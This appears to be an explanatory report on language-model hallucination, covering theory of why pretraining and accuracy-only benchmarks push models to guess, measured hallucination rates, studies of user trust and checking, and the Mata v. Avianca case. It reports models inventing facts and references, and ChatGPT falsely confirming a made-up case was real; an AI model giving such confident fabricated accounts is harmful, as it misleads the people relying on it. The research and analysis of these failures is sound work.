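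Small errors in a verifier's scores can also add up even when it never wrongly rejects an answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a simple example. A generator writes a string from the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and any string without a *c* is acceptable. The ideal system would choose *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the verifier's scores are 10% too high for every partial string ending in *a*. The system then chooses *a* about 52.4% of the time at each step. The bias hardly shows in a string of 10 letters, but a string of 1,000 has 524 *a*'s on average instead of 500. An unbiased system would reach 524 only about 7% of the time. The strings are all still acceptable, but their mix moves further from the intended one as they get longer.

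In the second example, the verifier's score always reflects how good the solution was before the latest step, so every option for that step gets the same score. A system that uses these scores to choose the next step does no better than one with no verifier, even though each score contains useful information about the step before.

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is to let the system either add a step or erase the last one at each point, with probabilities that depend on the verifier's scores and on the generator. The system can then undo a step that looked good at first if the next score shows that it was bad. They prove that, for a broad class of verifier errors, this keeps the errors from building up as the solution gets longer. In experiments that included writing balanced brackets and Python test cases, the method matched the intended mix of outputs better than simpler methods that never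 go back.

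## Why do language models hallucinate, and how often?

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, whose birthday and PGGB examples appeared earlier, give an account of why models write plausible falsehoods. They prove that the first stage of training pushes models towards certain kinds of error. They then argue that many of these errors survive later training because the usual ways of grading models reward guessing.

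In that first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* then uses methods such as reinforcement learning to turn the base model into an assistant.

Some hallucinations are copies of mistakes in the training text, but the proof assumes that the text contains no mistakes. A model trained only on true statements could avoid writing false ones by always replying "I don't know" or by only repeating its training text word for word. But either model would be bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining rewards.

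### How a generator can act as a verifier

A language model can be tested on whether it can tell valid statements from wrong ones, using a test with half of each. The valid statements come from the same source as the training text, and the wrong ones are picked at random from all the plausible errors. Because the model assigns a probability to every text, it can accept statements whose probability is above a threshold and reject the rest. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%.

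They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and the misclassification rate is the share of test statements that the model sorts wrongly. V is the number of valid answers, which can include "I don't know". The last term, δ, is a calibration gap. Some answers get a probability above the threshold from the model, and δ is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training text.

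The factor of 2 comes from the two ways in which the model can fail the test:

- It can accept a wrong answer. The wrong answers divide half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2E) of it. But the model accepts an answer only if it writes that answer with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much.
- It can reject a valid answer. Suppose the valid answers below the threshold make up 30% of the training text, and so 15% of the test. Apart from the gap δ, the model also places 30% of its own output below the threshold. Little of this can be valid, because there are only V valid answers and each gets at most 1/E. Nearly all of the 30% is therefore wrong, which is again twice 15%.

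Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold, so the model rejects every date. It misclassifies all the right dates and none of the wrong ones, so its misclassification rate is 50%. No answer is above the threshold, so δ is zero. With one valid answer, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

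The theorem's minimum error rate falls as δ grows. Suppose "I don't know" makes up 10% of the training replies about birthdays, and a model gives that reply every time. Then δ is 90 percentage points, which cancels the rest of the formula and brings the minimum error rate to zero. But to lower the minimum this way, a model has to depart from the mix of replies in its training text.

Pretraining discourages such departures because it adjusts the model to give the training text as high a probability as possible. If the answers above the threshold made up 80% of the model's output but only 70% of the training text, scaling down all their probabilities by the same factor would improve the fit. In a well-trained model, training has already made this simple correction, so δ should be small.

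This kind of calibration concerns the probabilities a model assigns to texts, not the confidence it states to a user, so an assistant can have a large δ and still report its uncertainty accurately.

The theorem also sets only a minimum, and the true error rate can be much higher. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to a person's real birthday and 40% to one wrong date. It accepts both dates and correctly rejects the other 363. It does almost perfectly on the test because the test picks wrong dates at random, so the one the model accepts rarely appears. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of zero, yet the model is wrong 40% of the time when asked for the birthday.

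### Where the number of possible answers comes in

For multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a simpler bound without δ. If there are C choices, then

error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × m

where m is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type can reach with any threshold. The table shows the result when m is 10%.

| Choices (C) | Factor | Minimum error rate | Chance that a blind guess is right |
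|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 15% | 25% |
| 32 | 1.94 | 19.4% | 3% |
| 365 | 1.99 | 19.9% | 0.3% |

The factor cannot exceed 2, so most of the increase comes within the first few choices. Going from 4 choices to 365 raises the minimum error rate by only a third, but it makes a random guess about 90 times less likely to be right. Having many possible answers therefore does the most harm when a model is guessing.

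Even with only two choices, a model can fail if it is the wrong type for the task. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. As a result, m is 50%, and the model gets at least half of these sentences wrong.

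A similar weakness explains why DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, spells out the word and counts one D. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSeek-V3 failed because it modeled the task poorly, not because of a gap in its training text.

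### Facts that appear only once

No pattern lets a model work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, that it has not seen. Its error rate on such facts therefore depends on how many are missing from the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate the missing share with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays are not in the text.

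The training text has no information about those missing dates, so Kalai and colleagues treat the right dates as if someone drew them at random after training, which changes nothing for the model. For these people, no threshold separates right dates from wrong ones better than a coin toss would. The misclassification rate is therefore at least half of 20%, and multiplying by the factor of 2 gives an error rate of at least 20%.

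The full result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once and N is the number of statements. The third term allows for luck in which facts the text happens to contain. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates, no calibration gap and a billion statements, the minimum error rate is 19%. With a million statements it falls to 8%, and with 10,000 the formula says nothing. The bound is also close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that errs at a rate of almost exactly s.

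That model has memorized every birthday in its training text, including those that appear once, so it errs only on birthdays missing from that text. The facts that appear once provide an estimate of how much is missing, but the theorem does not imply that a model will get those facts wrong. The 20% also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. If they ask mostly about celebrities, the error rate will be lower.

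The theory fits the observation that models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, since both appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the link between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination.

References to books and articles fit this explanation less well. Most publications appear in many places, such as CVs, web pages and other papers' reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data. Yet made-up references are a well-known kind of hallucination. This is consistent with a minimum error rate, but it means that counting rare facts misses an important cause. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would.

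Kalai and colleagues list other causes too. The training text contains errors, such as conspiracy theories, which a base model may repeat. Some questions require more computing than any model can do, such as decrypting a message without the key. A question may also look like a common one but differ in a detail. For example, they suggest that some models wrongly answer the trick question "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" because such questions are rare in their training text.

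### Is hallucination unavoidable?

All of these bounds apply to calibrated base models, which hardly anyone chats with. Even so, some researchers argue that every language model must hallucinate.

One argument links hallucination to breadth, the range of valid things a model can write. A model that only repeats its training text makes no errors but can say nothing new. To go beyond that text, it has to infer what else is valid. According to Kalai and colleagues, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) and Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) show that for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training text will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce some valid output.

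Kalai and colleagues answer the stronger claim, that hallucination is inevitable, with a counterexample. A system could combine a calculator with a database of fixed questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but by their theorem it would have a large δ, meaning poor calibration, because it would abstain far more often than ordinary text does. Post-training can also move a model away from calibration in this sense, and GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy less closely after reinforcement learning than before.

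The counterexample shows that hallucination is avoidable, but the trade-off with breadth remains because the database avoids errors by refusing nearly every question. A useful assistant has to answer most of the questions it can answer correctly and abstain on those it can't, so it needs a way to distinguish them.

More knowledge does not always make it easier for a model to determine whether it can answer a question. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can abstain, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate whether that is enough to answer correctly. Larger models will also never reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer. For example, a person's birthday may not be written down anywhere a model can read. A model can reliably avoid a false answer to such questions only by abstaining.

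### Why later training still leaves models guessing

Post-training reduces hallucinations, and it could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist partly because of how developers measure success. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model therefore scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining, however small its chance of being right.

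Guessing 1,000 unknown birthdays would produce about 3 right answers and 997 wrong ones. Accuracy scores give credit for the right answers but don't penalize the wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An "I don't know" reply could therefore score lower than one with made-up facts.

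Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show the effect on rankings.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini was more accurate overall than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini answered, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. o4-mini's higher overall accuracy came from guessing. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%.

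The same grading can discourage developers from adopting methods that reduce hallucinations. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested one simple method on four models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system submitted the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The wrong-answer rates below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

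| Model | Right, single answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered accuracy for all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. If each wrong answer loses one point, the check improves all four scores. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state such a penalty in the question, so a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

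The argument about grading is weaker than the theorem about pretraining. It shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, and the experiment shows that those scores would make a useful method look bad. Neither shows how much of the guessing in today's models comes from this pressure. A direct test would train the same base model under two grading rules and compare the results, whereas this experiment changed only the prompts and the scoring. Developers also choose their own training rewards, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, and blaming shared benchmarks shifts some responsibility away from the companies that train the models.

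However, other benchmark builders share this diagnosis. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, gave the same reason for launching AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers. The firm makes an exception for work such as writing new software features, where an attempt that may fail can still be useful. Users can often check a program by running it, but they can't check a made-up fact this way.

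The incentives are also starting to change. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now counts for 10% of the firm's main index and avoiding hallucinations for another 5%. Suppose a model can reliably answer half the questions and would guess right on a fifth of the rest. If it guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 60%, but every failure is a hallucination, so it earns 6 of the 15 available points. If it abstains on the rest, its accuracy is 50% and it never hallucinates, so it earns 10 points. Guessing would be the best policy if only accuracy counted, but under this scoring it lowers the model's score by 4 points.

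Artificial Analysis has made a similar change to a benchmark of legal work. A legal document that meets every other requirement now gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, according to the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

### How often do current models hallucinate?

AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

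Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% therefore does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false.

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is much lower. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which can be used with the other figures to estimate values for the whole test.

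| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy is between 65% and 79%. It therefore answers between 12% and 21% of the questions incorrectly.

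A model can have a higher hallucination rate than another and still make fewer false statements. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it can answer more questions correctly and has fewer left to guess at. A model with little knowledge can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%. This fits the Māori example, in which abstaining is easiest for the model with the least knowledge.

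The share of a model's answers that are right is a more useful figure for someone reading one. Leaving out partly right answers, this share is about 96% for Gemini 4 Argon, 93% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 87% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 79% for Claude Opus 5.5. The current version of the test leaves out questions that most models had learned to answer, so the remaining questions are hard and errors should be rarer in everyday use.

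The hallucination rates of OpenAI's models have fallen a long way, but not steadily. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Longer reasoning has mixed effects. It lets a model count letters correctly, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated less when it reasoned. But Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. This may be because a model that thinks for longer more often finds an answer that seems good enough to give. Across Claude Fable 5.2's three highest effort settings, the hallucination rate implied by its scores stays close to 57%, while accuracy rises from 77% to 79%.

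The same model can have very different hallucination rates on different tests. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later the same day gave 2%. Artificial Analysis measured about 50%. The gap probably reflects different questions and denominators more than disagreement about how the model behaves, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which questions and denominator were used.

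Which model is best on AA-Omniscience depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, Claude Fable 5.2 comes first. When the penalty exceeds about three points, Gemini 4 Carbon overtakes it, even though its share of correct answers is 21 percentage points lower. Above about four points, Gemini 4 Argon does best, although it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

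## What does hallucination do to users' trust?

A person deciding whether to act on a chatbot's answer is a verifier and, like any verifier, can use a wrong answer or reject a right one. If hallucinations only make people trust chatbots less, people will use wrong answers less often but reject right ones more often.

### Trust, reliance and two ways to fail

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and each has several parts. According to *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), psychologists separate the decision to depend on a partner from beliefs about the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity. For a chatbot, ability mostly means getting answers right, while benevolence and integrity have more to do with the company that runs it.

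Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey reviewed research on how consumers respond to hallucinated advice. According to a summary of their article by Analysis Group (2026), earlier researchers often confused scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (consulting a source) and reliance (using the answer in a decision).

*Over-reliance* means acting on wrong answers, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives three users the same 100 answers, 80 of which are right, and each user treats the answers differently.

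| | Right answers used | Wrong answers used | Share of used answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses every answer | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| Uses a random half | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% |
| Can usually tell right from wrong | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 95% |

The user who picks a random half avoids 10 wrong answers but gives up 40 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good, and in that case using none of the answers would be better still. A general loss of trust therefore doesn't make a user's decisions more accurate. Being able to tell which answers to doubt does help.

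*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) describes the goal as calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the system can do. Users also need to trust correct answers more than wrong ones, because trust that matches the system's accuracy only on average doesn't help them decide which answers to rely on. For the same reason, a model's calibrated confidence is of little use if it doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

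Attempts to make users more careful often lead them to rely less on correct and incorrect answers alike. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study of several such interventions, which reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance. It also cites a proposal to measure reliance on correct and incorrect advice separately, because a single measure cannot show whether users tell good advice from bad.

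### Does a hallucination reduce trust?

Yona and colleagues put the usual claim in the title of their paper, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust*. Ryser and colleagues examined this claim with an online survey about people's own experience of ChatGPT, which had four multiple-choice and eleven open questions. They recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 192 people completed the survey between 6 December 2024 and 8 January 2025. Of these, 94% lived in Germany or Switzerland. Five had never used a language model and skipped most of the questions. Of the other 187, 82% knew about hallucinations and 68% said they had come across one.

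When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of respondents reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Few described giving up on the technology. One had gone back to searching with Google, and another had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. Several said their trust depended on the task. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct.

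Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the context rather than distrust everything. Only a minority of respondents reported a large loss of trust, which supports the claim that people do not come to distrust everything. But the survey did not compare anyone's trust with the accuracy of the answers they received from language models, so it does not show that the adjusted trust was any better calibrated.

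The 49% is also hard to interpret. It may include people who had never noticed a hallucination, since 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure, and people who had little trust to begin with. The survey also showed participants an example of a hallucination, which changed some of their answers. One wrote afterwards that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Ryser and colleagues regard their sample as representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds, partly because of its size, but a large group of volunteers can still differ from the public.

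Experiments can measure trust without relying on people's memories. In 2015, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts, then asked all participants to bet on either the model or a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Their loss of trust led to under-reliance, because they chose the worse forecaster.

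In 2023, Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues used a betting game to track users' trust in an AI system over time. A few confident wrong answers were enough to damage participants' trust, which recovered very slowly, and participants also did worse at the game. Because trust recovers slowly, someone who used an unreliable model in 2023 may still be rejecting good answers from a better one.

An apology or explanation might help trust recover faster. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) cites research on human relationships, in which a well-handled repair can save a relationship after a breach of trust and sometimes deepen it. It also cites studies in which blunt refusals made chatbot users less satisfied, and it proposes a framework for better recovery messages. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* adds that repair depends on the kind of breach and on how the other party responds. But an apology does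 not make a chatbot's next answer more likely to be right, so if it restores trust, users who had relied on the chatbot too little may just start relying on it too much again.

In both betting experiments, participants found out which predictions were wrong. Chatbot users often don't find out which answers are wrong, and the errors they miss can't reduce their trust.

### Why users miss errors

In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 58% of participants who had encountered hallucinations said they recognised them mainly by poor content, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers. Another 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. These signs expose the most obvious errors, so people base their sense of how often a model hallucinates on those.

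Users' trust can grow faster than a model's reliability if they notice a smaller share of its mistakes as it improves. Suppose an older model gets 20% of its answers wrong and users notice half of its mistakes, so they see an error in 10% of answers. A newer model gets only 5% wrong, but users notice just one mistake in ten, so they see an error in 0.5% of answers. The newer model makes a quarter as many mistakes but appears to make a twentieth as many. These figures are invented, but unit tests and AI judges miss a larger share of stronger models' mistakes, and human readers may too.

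Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied which errors human readers missed. Three evaluators and two analysts, all researchers in communication technology, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat (Mistral's chatbot) without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The first round had ten questions about real events, and the second had seven about everyday problems, such as the rights of bus passengers. In both, the evaluators scored answers from 1 to 5 on many criteria. The third round had six questions about laws, events and documents, some of which did not exist, and the evaluators only had to report errors.

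Longer answers and longer lists of references tended to get better scores, even when the references were weak or irrelevant. Gemini wrote 1,551 words on the rights of passengers whose bus is late, and Le Chat wrote 386, but the analysts found that quality did not rise with length. Evaluators also asked for detail beyond the scope of the question and rarely objected to irrelevant material.

Scores were also often inconsistent. Three evaluators judging the relevance of one answer about a train journey gave it the lowest, the middle and the highest score. Evaluators often mixed up criteria such as correctness and depth, which suggests that they scored a general impression rather than each quality separately.

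In the third round, Gemini described the outcomes of an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels that never took place, and supported them with respectable sources on related subjects. Le Chat wrote that UNESCO had adopted a charter on AI education in May 2025, although no such charter exists. Gemini correctly replied that the charter did not exist, but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in this field, and none of the evaluators objected to the list. This failure is fairly mild, because a reader of Gemini's answer would still have learned the most important fact, though Oliveira and colleagues treat it as striking.

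Three evaluators are too few for firm conclusions. The study also did not isolate the effect of length, so longer answers may have scored better partly because they contained more useful information. But the evaluators were academics who knew they were looking for problems, so ordinary users would probably miss more.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) considered length separately from accuracy. Participants saw a model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and judged how likely the answers were to be right. The study used two measures to compare these judgements with the model's internal confidence. The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well people and the model can tell right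 answers from wrong ones.

Participants overestimated how often the answers were right when they read the explanations that models write by default. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps between confidence and accuracy shrank when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence. The section on signals of doubt examines this remedy.

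Judging people's knowledge by the length and polish of their answers is often reasonable, because someone who knows little about a subject will struggle to write three well-organised pages about it. But a language model can write three such pages about a summit that never happened, so judging its answers the same way misleads readers.

Explanations can mislead readers for a similar reason. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites an experiment in which explanations made users rely more on both right and wrong answers. Providing sources made users rely less on the wrong answers, as did inconsistencies within an explanation. In another study, some explanations did not reflect how the model had reached its answer. When users saw these explanations on their own, they rated the answers as highly as answers with genuine explanations.

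References help only if users check them. In their review of earlier research, Ryser and colleagues report that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are irrelevant or made up. Trust usually falls once people look up the references and find they are wrong.

### Do people check?

In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's answers, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. The researchers also cite two much larger surveys from 2025 that seem to contradict this. In a global study by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and over half reported making mistakes at work because they relied on it too much. The accounting firm EY found that fewer than a third of users regularly checked AI-generated content, and in Germany only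 27% did.

Much of the disagreement may come from the wording, since someone who checks selectively also relies on some answers without checking them. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 62% said they checked selectively or never, close to KPMG's 66%. The 38% who said they always check is probably an overestimate, because some participants who claimed to verify everything also admitted that they accepted ChatGPT's summaries uncritically. Being asked about hallucinations also encourages people to describe themselves as careful.

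Participants gave sensible reasons for choosing which answers to check. One participant was more likely to check an answer if a mistake would do more harm, if they knew too little to judge the answer themselves, or if it seemed illogical. These reasons resemble the earlier rule for deciding which claims are worth checking.

People can misjudge how likely an answer is to be wrong. Another participant checked answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear", but a hallucination usually seems neither. People who decide what to check by how an answer looks will mostly check the obvious errors, which they would have caught anyway, and skip the plausible ones.

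People who get news from chatbots follow links to the sources only some of the time. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 9% of respondents in 27 countries and territories use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source. That is roughly four in ten of those who use chatbots for news. The most common reason for clicking, given by 51% of those who click, was to get more detail, so not every click is meant to check the answer. But chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to click to verify the news or learn about its source.

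Software developers also value sources more than they visit them. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 93% said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 16% now visit the site more often to check where an AI answer came from, a smaller share than the year before. Developers can often check an answer by running the code, so the others are not necessarily careless.

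### Why use grows where trust is low

Use of AI systems such as ChatGPT has grown quickly. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025) found that weekly use across six countries rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The institute's next survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covered nine countries. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), a summary by one of the report's authors, reports that weekly use in the original six countries reached 51%.

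Whether trust is low depends on which people the survey asks.

| Who answered | What they were asked about | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| People who do not use chatbots | News from chatbots | 17% |
| Everyone | News from chatbots | 20% |
| People who use chatbots for any purpose | News from chatbots | 44% |
| People who use AI for news | Its news | 72% |
| People who ask AI factual questions | Its answers | 75% |

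The top three figures come from the Reuters Institute's international news survey and the other two from the nine-country survey that Simon describes, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. In these figures, trust is low mostly among people who don't use chatbots, and most people who use AI for a particular purpose trust it for that purpose. People who trust chatbots may be more likely to start using them, or using them may increase trust. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether the 75% are right to trust the answers.

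People use AI more for speed and convenience than for reliability. In Simon's figures, 64% chose faster and easier answers as a main reason for using it, and 56% chose being able to interact in ordinary language. Only 21% said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. People can use a tool they only partly trust if it saves time and a mistake would do little harm.

Developers are the clearest example of use growing while trust falls. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Yet ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 40% to 29% by 2025. In a breakdown of the 2025 survey with slightly different figures, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it and only 3% trusted it highly.

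Average trust among users can fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 40 of 100 developers use AI, and 30 of the 40 trust it. If another 40 start using it because their colleagues do, and only 10 of these trust it, the share of users who trust it falls from 75% to 50%. Employers may add to this effect. In a survey reported in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026), executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI over themselves. If executives decide which tools a company adopts, many employees may use tools that they trust less than the executives do.

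Stack Overflow changed the possible answers in its latest survey, so the apparent rise in developers with some trust in AI output, from 31% to 87% in a year, may not show a recovery. In 2026, developers chose from these options.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
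| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

A developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could have chosen the most popular answer in 2026 without becoming more trusting. Someone who tests every program before using it relies on the tests at least as much as on the model. Attitudes may still have improved, since 62% of developers now view AI tools favourably, compared with 60% in 2025, but that rise is far smaller than the jump from 31% to 87%.

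The 2026 answers help explain why use grows where trust is low. For nearly half of the developers, trust depends on whether the AI's output is easy to check, and programming offers many easy checks. People with the same attitude would not use AI for tasks where checking takes as long as doing the work.

### Doubts that have nothing to do with accuracy

Fewer hallucinations would not remove every kind of distrust. A user may believe that a chatbot's answers are usually right but doubt the company's benevolence and integrity, because they object to how it handles personal data or suspect it of putting its own interests first. Another user may like the company and trust its chatbot too much. A survey that measures only whether people "trust AI" mixes these views together.

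Some people distrust text simply because an AI wrote it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* cites a study in which people trusted content more when its label named a human author than when it named an AI, even though the content was identical, so errors cannot explain the difference. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, some of the five people who had never used a language model doubted its quality, while others had principled reasons, such as wanting to think for themselves.

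Low trust in news from chatbots may also partly reflect low trust in news generally. Only 37% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's international survey trust most news most of the time. Making a chatbot more accurate would do little to reassure someone who doubts the newspapers it summarises.

### Fabricated citations in court

Courts keep an unusually good record of over-reliance on language models, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases that a lawyer cites. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight in 2019. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions to support a reply. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply and filed it on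 1 March 2023 without checking the citations.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find several of the cases. In April, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered LoDuca to provide copies. LoDuca and Schwartz filed what looked like extracts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had made these up too. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real. It replied that the case was real and that he could find it in the main legal databases. He later told the court he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases.

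Six of the decisions did not exist. On 22 June 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge to whom ChatGPT had falsely attributed an opinion. Castel wrote that using a reliable AI tool for help is not inherently improper, but he faulted the lawyers for filing invented decisions and standing by them after the court had questioned them. Schwartz had tried to check the decisions by asking ChatGPT, the same system that had invented them. A search in a legal database would have revealed the error in minutes.

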